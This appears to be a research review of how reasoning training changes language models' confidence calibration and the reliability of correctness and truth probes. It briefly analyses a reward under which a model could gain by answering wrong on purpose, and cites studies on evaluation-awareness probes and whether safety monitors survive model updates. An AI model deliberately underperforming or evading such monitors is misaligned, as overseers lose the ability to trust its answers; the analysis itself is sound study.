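Chat models' confidence estimates improved after the models saw three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as that of its reasoning-trained counterpart, while Qwen2.5's fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE's from 0.118 to 0.096. AUROC rose in all three. Much of the reasoning-trained models' advantage therefore comes from what they write before stating their confidence, and a model can gain that part without reasoning training. Length alone isn't enough, because making the reasoning-trained models continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration.

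### What a correctness-only reward leaves open

None of this shows that RLVR itself improves calibration. The comparison models were chat models, which are usually overconfident, and R1-Distill-Qwen learned its reasoning by imitation. Rewarding correct answers does not directly train a model to state its confidence accurately. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 0.6, 1.0 or nothing at all. The stated confidence can therefore drift as training changes the rest of the model.

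Token confidence is different, because the reward directly changes the probabilities of responses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response, unless another term in the objective keeps the probabilities spread out. Their proof shows only that this is one of the best policies, since spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. In either case, the probability of being correct goes to 1. On questions where the model remains unsure, the reward favors always giving the most likely answer, for the same reason as in RLHF.

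The two readouts can therefore change for different reasons. RLVR pushes token confidence up, but whatever happens to stated confidence is a side effect.

### Adding a penalty for inaccurate confidence

Damani's group at MIT changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the stated confidence. The model then receives

z − (q − z)²

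The first part is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected penalty is 0.24 when it states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 when it states 1.0. Its expected reward is 0.36 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

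A penalty for inaccurate confidence could encourage a model to give deliberately wrong answers, because it could then state a confidence of 0 and avoid the penalty. The reward for correctness prevents this. When the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward, and a deliberately wrong one has an expected reward of 0. Some other scoring rules don't have this property. If the logarithmic penalty replaced the squared error, the answer with a 60% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, and the model would get a higher reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

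The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion parameters. Their main runs used no supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained one set of models on math problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table gives results on the kind of question used in training and on other datasets.

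| Training data | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math | Base | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
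| | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| | Calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Damani and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE fell substantially on the training tasks and got worse only on the other datasets. The likely reason is that the RLVR model stated a confidence close to 100% almost every time. On HotpotQA, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be if the model were always certain. A model that is always certain has a lower ECE when it is right more often, so ECE improved on the tasks where accuracy rose.

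The base model was also poorly calibrated. It was right only 40% of the time on HotpotQA, yet its average stated confidence was about 0.93 if it was overconfident throughout. Base models' stated confidence is often this inaccurate even when their token probabilities are well calibrated.

The calibration reward worked well on the training tasks and lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with RLVR. It also improved calibration on other tasks, but ECE there was still high, at 0.21 or 0.25. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

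Asking the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on other datasets. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the others, even when told not to write such an analysis. Changing the reward therefore lowered ECE far more than prompting did. But the RLVR model's HotpotQA responses averaged only 92 tokens, or 224 with the analysis, which left little room for the alternatives and second thoughts that seemed to help the larger models in the May study.

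### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma's group argues that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward makes the two goals conflict. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to a question are right, with a confidence of 0.95, and the rest are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. The average confidence is 0.91, well above the accuracy of 0.6. To become more accurate, the model must shift probability toward the right responses. Because those responses have higher confidence, the shift raises the average confidence, while calibration requires it to fall.

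The proof assumes that the model is overconfident on the question and that correct responses tend to have higher confidence. It then shows that the direction of change that improves accuracy fastest has a negative inner product with the one that improves calibration fastest.

The result depends on treating accuracy as a fixed target when calculating how to improve calibration. In the example, moving ten percentage points of probability from wrong to right responses raises average confidence from 0.91 to 0.92, but it also raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.31 to 0.22. The argument also assumes that the confidence of each response is fixed, but a model that states its confidence after answering can lower the number without changing the answer. The combined reward used by Damani's group is highest when the model gives its most likely answer with an accurate confidence,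 so any conflict would affect how training proceeds, not the best outcome it could reach.

To avoid the conflict, the researchers developed DCPO, a method that rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness and the stated confidence tokens only for accuracy as a forecast. The target for that forecast combines the response's own result with the success rate of all the responses sampled for the same question.

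They tested it on the released Qwen3 8B model with its thinking mode switched off. The table shows averages over five math tests before and after ordinary RLVR.

| Readout | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE fell for both readouts, again while accuracy rose. AUROC also fell for both, which is better evidence of harm because higher accuracy doesn't automatically lower AUROC.

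The paper's evidence that RLVR increases overconfidence rests on a third measure, positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. The rise is hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248. The researchers must have calculated PCE another way. The average token confidences they report, above 0.88, also seem too high for their definition. They say they multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which would give a 500-token solution a score below 0.01 even if each token had a probability of 0.99.

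DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers did not separate the two rewards, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This is good evidence, independent of the proof, that separating the rewards helped in their setup.

The evidence that a combined reward lowers accuracy is weaker. On the math tests, the model that Damani's group trained with a combined reward reached 56.5% accuracy, against 57.4% for the ordinary RLVR model when both stated their confidence. The RLVR model's higher figure of 60.4% comes from runs that scored token confidence instead. With stated confidence, the combined reward led to higher accuracy on three of the five math tests and lower accuracy on the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. It also led to lower accuracy on all three programming tests, by 1 to 5 points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors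 for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also compared the two approaches on Qwen3 8B and found higher math accuracy with the combined reward than with ordinary RLVR (65.3% against 64.2%). Combining the rewards may risk some loss of accuracy, but it doesn't consistently cause one.

### Too few confidence values

That September 2026 paper, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identifies a different obstacle. It sampled ten responses per question from released Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 models. Each model gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values, whether the answers were right or wrong, and stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses.

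Reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this because it learns only from responses the model actually produces. For a given answer, the pressure to use a confidence value more often is

(probability of stating that value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.60 in the other 2%. With the squared-error penalty, the expected rewards are −0.3625 for 0.95 and −0.24 for 0.60, so 0.60 is better. But because the model rarely states 0.60, the pressure toward it is only about 0.0024, and it becomes more common only slowly. If the model used both values equally often, the pressure would be about 0.031, thirteen times as strong.

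The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B with the combined reward. The model continued to use few different confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that AUROC did not rise during training, which suggests that the model only moved its few most-used values closer to its average accuracy. Their final results don't fully support this, since AUROC on the math tests rose from 0.72 for the released model to 0.82 after training.

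A model that uses only a few confidence values can still rank its answers well if it gives the lower values to answers that are likely to be wrong. In the May 2025 experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC rose once the hedges were gone, even though it then used almost only two values, 95% and 65%.

To broaden the range, the researchers added a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and gave each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a question the model solves 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They used equal numbers of responses for every target value and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses.

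With this preparation, the combined reward's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Its AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on math and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. Four other methods of training confidence, including DCPO, also improved on both measures. A limited range of starting confidence values therefore seems to be an obstacle that the choice of reward alone does not remove.

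### Before, during and after the reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that the answer it has just produced is right. Confidence stated before reasoning estimates the first, and confidence stated afterwards estimates the second. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. Half of the attempts end in a successful check and are right 90% of the time, while the other half leave something unresolved and are right 30% of the time. Before reasoning, the best forecast is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. Afterwards, the forecast can be 0.9 or 0.3 depending on the attempt, and the expected error falls to 0.15. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more informative.

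Finlay's group at Cohere Labs trained models to state two confidences, rewarding the first for matching the share of successful attempts and the second for matching the result of the particular attempt. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced ECE on math problems by 52.5% compared with the best single-confidence method, and accuracy stayed within 2.1 points of the most accurate method.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (July 2026), Li, Du and colleagues measured token confidence at all three moments. They trained three models from the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on the same math problems. One learned by SFT on correct solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and another by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

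Their confidence score is the average of −log p over the most likely next tokens. It is high when the model strongly favors one continuation. With two candidates, for example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97. Because the score isn't a probability, it can be used to rank problems or solutions but not to compute an ECE.

The first column below shows how well the score before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would solve a problem, as judged by a majority vote over its solutions. The other columns give the accuracy of a vote over all the solutions and of a vote over only the 10% with the highest average confidence. All figures are averages over four math tests.

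| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning leaves a model poor at judging difficulty before it reasons but gives it the most useful confidence afterwards. However, the score before reasoning still carries information about difficulty. Its AUROC of 0.320 means that it ranks problems backwards, and reversing it would give 0.680, better than distillation's 0.644. The score only measures how strongly the model favors a particular opening token, and after this training a predictable opening apparently goes with harder problems.

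During reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence distinguished right from wrong solutions only after the model had committed to an approach. The SFT model's confidence distinguished them for most of the solution, which made it useful for stopping bad attempts early. On the AIME 2024 competition, stopping low-confidence attempts until 30% of the tokens remained raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. With distillation, confidence was informative early but later became higher in wrong solutions than in right ones.

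A weakness of the voting results is that discarding 90% of the solutions can reduce accuracy simply because fewer votes remain, even if confidence is mildly informative. A vote among a random 10% would have shown how much of the loss for SFT and distillation was due to having fewer votes. The gain for reinforcement learning is more convincing because it came despite the smaller vote.

It conflicts with a result from Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026). In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, they used perplexity to rank right and wrong solutions to the same question, treating lower perplexity as higher confidence. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math models with a correctness reward, accuracy rose but the ranking steadily got worse.

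They explain this by rewriting the training objective in terms of pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong solution to the same question. Ordinary RLVR in effect maximizes the sum, over all pairs, of the right solution's average log-probability minus the wrong one's. An increase in this difference counts equally whether or not the pair is already in the right order. With two pairs, differences of 3 and −1 add up to 2, while differences of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to only 1. The first case therefore scores higher, although one of its pairs is in the wrong order and both pairs in the second are in the right order. The argument shows that RLVR isn't guaranteed to improve the ranking, but not that it must make the ranking worse. The researchers' alternative gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it improved the ranking by up to 15%, with accuracy similar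 to or better than ordinary RLVR's.

### Confident errors in the Tülu 3 lineage

*The Alignment Paradox* measured the token confidence of Tülu 3 models from each training stage on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered directly, without written reasoning. Token confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92 scores about 0.96. A confident error is a wrong answer that scores at least 0.95. Long sentences rarely score that high because many of their words could have been different, but the Tülu answers averaged about three tokens at every stage.

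The number of confident errors rose at each stage. That alone isn't enough to show worse calibration, but the paper also reports how many confident answers were correct, and the last column combines the two counts.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
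| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Answers with at least 95% confidence should be right at least 95% of the time. The base model met that standard, but each later checkpoint fell further below it, while high token confidence became more common. Most of the decline happened before RLVR, which reduced the accuracy of confident answers by only about two points.

The paper reports 63 confident errors for the base model in this comparison but 38 in its main results, and its figures for the two datasets add up to 23. The reported 13.7-fold increase over the base model therefore depends on which count is right. The discrepancy doesn't affect the increase from SFT to DPO to RLVR.

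### How much of the conflict remains

The findings are easier to reconcile when sorted by how and when the researchers measured confidence, which model they compared against, and what they asked.

| Study | Readout and moment | Compared with | Questions | After reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated, after long reasoning | Chat models | Facts, multiple choice | Lower ECE, usually better ranking |
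| Damani and colleagues | Stated, after short reasoning | Own base model | Same as training | Lower ECE, worse ranking |
| | | | Other datasets | Higher ECE, worse ranking |
| Ma and colleagues | Stated and token, after answering | Same model before RLVR | Math | Lower ECE, worse ranking |
| Li and colleagues | Token, before reasoning | Original chat model | Math | Reversed ranking |
| | Token, after reasoning | Original chat model | Math | More useful for voting |
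| Wang and colleagues | Token, after reasoning | Same model before RLVR | Math | Worse ranking |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Token, no reasoning | DPO checkpoint | Facts | More confident errors |

The original disagreement mostly disappears, because a reasoning-trained model can state its confidence more accurately than a chat model, by writing out its doubts first, and still be overconfident. RLVR can also make a model more certain without raising its ECE, as long as accuracy improves enough. This explains why ECE fell on the kinds of questions used in training and rose on others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found the same pattern in Qwen3 8B after ordinary RLVR, with ECE falling from 0.344 to 0.315 on math and rising from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects.

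The effect on ranking is still unclear. In that comparison, the AUROC of stated confidence on math barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73, whereas Ma and colleagues saw it fall from 0.61 to 0.53 after training the same model on a similar set of problems. Ma and colleagues had switched off the model's thinking mode, so the length of the reasoning could explain the different results, but neither group tested this. The disagreement over token confidence is also unresolved. The two groups started from different Qwen2.5 models and used different scores, one based on the likeliest next tokens and the other on the tokens the model actually wrote. Applying both scores to the same solutions would show whether the choice of score explains the disagreement.

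Results might differ again when confidence is measured by sampling. By this measure, base models tend to be underconfident when they reason in writing. RLVR concentrates the samples on answers the model already favors, so it could improve calibration at first and make the model overconfident only if training continued. Measuring sampled confidence at regular intervals during RLVR, starting from a base model, would test this.

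## Correctness probes in reasoning-trained models, 2025 to 2026

A reasoning-trained model often reaches several tentative answers before it settles on one. Its token confidence and stated confidence give some evidence of whether an answer is right, and since 2025 several groups have also looked for evidence in its activations. They use correctness probes, which resemble truth probes but classify the model's own answers or steps, usually labeled by comparison with an answer key. Truth probes classify statements that a researcher supplies, so every checkpoint gets the same statements with the same labels.

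RLVR makes correctness probes harder to compare across checkpoints because it changes which answers are correct. If a base model solves 40% of a set of problems and its RLVR successor solves 70%, many problems change label, and the successor's remaining errors are probably on the harder problems. Probes on the two models can therefore perform differently because they classify different answers, even if both models represent correctness equally well.

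### Checking answers midway through the reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (April 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested five R1-distilled models, which had learned their reasoning by supervised fine-tuning, and QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning. They split each model's reasoning into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each chunk's answer and compared it with the answer key. Chunks without an answer were merged with the nearest chunk that had one.

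For each chunk, the researchers saved the last layer's activation at the final token and trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was right. They allowed the classifier one hidden layer, but many of the best classifiers were linear. The table gives the probes' ECE on new problems from the dataset used in training. MATH contains competition problems, and KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

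| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Calibration was best on GSM8K and did not improve steadily with model size. Ranking, measured by AUROC, tended to improve with size and was better on mathematics than on logic. Zhang and colleagues write that every AUROC was above 0.7, although they also report 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on KnowLogic. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

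When the researchers tested a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on, its calibration worsened more than its ranking. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers as well as AIME's own probe did (an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.80), but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.10. A probe trained on MATH had an ECE of 0.28 on AIME. One likely cause is that 77% of this model's MATH training answers were right, compared with only 35% of its AIME training answers, so a probe trained on MATH overestimates how many AIME answers are right. Some probes didn't transfer at all, such as the GSM8K probe, whose AUROC of 0.56 on KnowLogic was barely better than guessing.

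The same group trained probes on earlier paragraphs of each chunk, before the answer appeared. On MATH, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, about 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. The early accuracies are less impressive than they look, because always guessing "right" would score well on data where most answers are right. AUROC, which such guessing can't inflate, also rose towards the answer.

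They compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Meta's chat model of the same size to test whether reasoning training matters. The chat model's probe was much worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and its calibration was much worse too. They took this as evidence that training on long reasoning strengthens self-verification, but I would expect a gap even without such an effect.

The chat model gives only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model. Long reasoning also contains written checks, and a probe can detect their outcome. A probe on the chat model's activations as it processes the reasoning model's text would show how much of the advantage comes from the text alone.

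Stopping R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer the probe scored above 0.9 reduced the number of tokens it wrote by 19%, while its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are correct but fails to use that information. However, the model was trained to imitate R1's long solutions, and that training did not reward stopping early.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

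A correctness probe can achieve a high AUROC by detecting only how hard a question is, although this does not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 30% right. Then 75% of right answers are to easy questions, and 87.5% of wrong answers are to hard ones. A probe that detects only difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.81, which is 0.75 × 0.875 plus half of the 0.3125 probability that a right and a wrong answer tie.

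Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this confound. Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (November 2026) made this comparison in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to judge whether a statement followed from some facts and rules. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then.

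On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin gave the baseline six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then reached 0.681, almost the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the probe and the baseline gave 0.734, but the uncertainty interval for the improvement included zero.

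The probe still ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question, compared with 52% for the baseline. Question difficulty can't explain this result, but how early each answer reached a conclusion might. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe ranked the right answer higher 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first and 52% of the time otherwise. A simple classifier given only the words of the question and the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so a large part of the signal was in the visible text.

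The result has not replicated elsewhere so far. The probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and in 57% on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which Ouro-RLTT was trained. Both intervals included 50%. Kirin treats these tests as unresolved, which is fair because few questions had both right and wrong answers.

### Predicting mistakes without correcting them

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether an error signal could also help a model fix its mistakes. They trained linear probes on 100 MATH problems, using the activation at the end of each solution. In Qwen2.5 3B, a chat model, the probe's AUROC on 200 new problems was 0.953, against 0.823 for agreement among five samples and 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.852.

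They then tried four ways of using the signal:

- **Steering:** Removing the error direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the model and the strength.
- **Choosing among attempts:** With 12 attempts per problem, picking the one the probe liked best gave the 3B model 62% accuracy. A random pick gave 56% and a majority vote 75%.
- **Retrying:** Asking for a revision only when the answer really was wrong raised accuracy by one point.
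- **Patching:** Replacing activations with those from a correct solution lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an even blend of the two lowered it to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The experiments support the practical part of that claim, since none of the four methods reliably corrected mistakes. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction in Ouro-RLTT, and none consistently improved the model's answers, although the tests were small.

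The claim about causes is harder to support. Activations from one solution may not fit the text of another, so patching can damage the output regardless of the error signal's role. Steering uses the probe's weights, but the direction that best detects a concept is usually a poor one for steering the model. Subtracting the error direction did raise the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 33% to 47% in the patching test. The rounded figures suggest that this test had about 15 problems, in which case the model solved two more.

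Choosing among finished attempts requires the probe to rank attempts at the same problem, but it doesn't require a causal signal. The probe had an AUROC of 0.953 yet barely beat a random choice at this task, so much of its score may come from detecting which problems are hard. The researchers' control is consistent with this. Wrong solutions from the 3B model got higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem, but the gap was 0.55 standard deviations, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores were normally distributed.

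For the reasoning-trained model, the control showed no reliable difference, and the estimate had the wrong sign. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions, so the test was weak, and the probe's 0.852 could still mostly reflect problem difficulty. The paper describes this model as trained by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made it by supervised fine-tuning, so the result can't show what RLVR does to an error signal.

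### Planted errors across an RLVR run

Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked such a signal during RLVR in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on GSM8K, saved every 200 training steps from step 200 to step 2,600. They took problems the model had solved, altered an early step of each solution by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or rescaling a result, and had the model continue from there. At each checkpoint, they trained a new probe to distinguish the altered solutions from the originals. The probe used the activation at a number in a later step that depended on the altered step. Both versions answer the same question, so the probe can't succeed by detecting how hard the question is.

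AUROC for the first kind of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the uncertainty in the individual values. It was similarly flat for the other two kinds. Over the same period, the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128.

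A flat line could mean that the method is too crude to detect change, so Bangera and Gupta trained control probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but were close to chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors.

The control is a good one, but it shows sensitivity to any change in the activations, not specifically to a change in how the model represents errors. The main probes might also be responding to unlikely numbers instead of mistakes, since the model would probably not have written the altered steps itself. Testing the probes on unusual but correct steps would help to separate the two.

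The scores depended heavily on the set-up. In a follow-up with slightly more examples, AUROC averaged 0.933 at the same layer and 0.983 at layer 6, where there was almost no room for RLVR to improve it.

The study covers one small model on one task, and the model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Its series of checkpoints also begins after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Bangera and Gupta suggest that an error probe trained on a base model should work across RLVR checkpoints, but they tested no base model and refitted their probes at each checkpoint. Their control makes transfer within this run plausible, since the activations at the reasoning steps hardly changed. It can't show whether a probe trained on the base model would still work after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

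### A base model's probe during reinforcement learning

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, September 2026) did apply a base model's probe unchanged during reinforcement learning, but the probe decoded something simpler than correctness. Each prompt paired names with one-word tasks at random and, after some distracting text, ended with "The task for [name] is:". The probe had to identify the paired task from the last token's activation. It therefore measured whether information from the prompt was still available, which involves neither facts about the world nor the quality of the model's answer.

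In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then stayed level through DPO and RLVR. The model's own recall failures also fell after SFT, from 194 of 400 prompts to 58, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

The separate reinforcement learning run used a version of Olmo 3 7B trained on code directly from the base model. Over 2,400 steps, its recall with ten pairs in the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while refitted probes showed no detected trend. But in a comparison across code training in the same paper, a refitted probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.792, which was statistically significant. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't reconcile the two findings, so it is unclear whether the model kept information it no longer used well.

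In that comparison, the base model's probe fell further, to 0.714. Refitting the probe recovered about half of the loss, so at least some of the information was still present in a form the old probe couldn't detect. Probes may therefore work less well after reinforcement learning, particularly when it starts directly from a base model.

### The missing test for truth probes

Researchers have tested whether statement-truth probes transfer from base models to RLVR models far less than they have tested transfer to chat models. The closest evidence on truth comes from studies that fitted new probes or directions at each training stage. Wu and Wei refitted probes on OLMo 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, and with plenty of labels the probes did about equally well on all three. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) rebuilt a truth direction at four stages of OLMo 2 32B to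 check their steering method. Steering along it changed the model's verdicts on political claims far more than steering in random directions did. Neither study shows whether the base model's direction would still work after further training.

Studies of other kinds of probe give some idea of what to expect from correctness probes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes for whether a model is being tested, and found that the direction changed between Olmo's base model and its SFT checkpoint, then changed very little. The directions in the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, while the base model's direction had a cosine with them of 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made a base model's safety probes unreliable,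 but that realigning the activations repaired them without new labels.

Kirin transferred probes from the RL-trained Ouro model to its base and Thinking versions. The probes ranked finished candidate answers by quality, and their accuracy was within 0.028 of that of probes trained directly on those versions. On a different task, tested with only 16 questions, the same kind of probe did not distinguish the model's own correct answers from its incorrect ones (AUROC 0.35 to 0.48).

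If truth behaves like these other features, most of the movement should happen during SFT, and a probe trained on the SFT checkpoint should work well on the final reasoning model. Researchers could test this directly with the public Olmo 3 checkpoints by training a truth probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints, and to the version that skipped SFT. Using the same plain statements, including negated ones, for every checkpoint would keep the labels fixed.

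## What probes and calibration can show about what a model represents

If a truth probe trained on a base model worked unchanged on the final reasoning model, researchers still wouldn't know what the probe detects. Calibration doesn't settle what a model represents either, because two models can be equally well calibrated while choosing their answers differently. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions with a reported confidence of 0.8 each time. One always gives the answer that people most often write, which is true for 80 of the questions. The other finds the true answer to 80 of the questions, whatever people write.

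| Number of right answers | Common opinion true (80 questions) | Common opinion false (20 questions) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows common opinion | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Tracks truth with 80% reliability | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Over the whole set, both models are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.5. Telling them apart requires picking out the 20 questions on which common opinion is wrong. On those, the first model is 80% confident and always wrong, while the second is right on 16. A benchmark without such questions would be misleading, because the model that follows common opinion would get everything right and appear to track the truth better.

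### Questions with popular wrong answers

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions for *TruthfulQA* that some people would answer falsely. They tested these on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them first. The full set covers 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They counted a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world.

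With its best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To test whether odd phrasing caused this, Lin and colleagues turned some questions into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on these, which suggests that they had learned the misconceptions from people's writing.

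The 2021 scores are weak evidence about current models, and a recent model's high score is hard to interpret. The questions have been public for five years, so the recent model's training data may contain them. "No comment" also counts as truthful, so tuning that makes a model more cautious can raise its score without changing what it represents. GPT-3's best result falls from 58% to 21% when answers must be informative as well as true.

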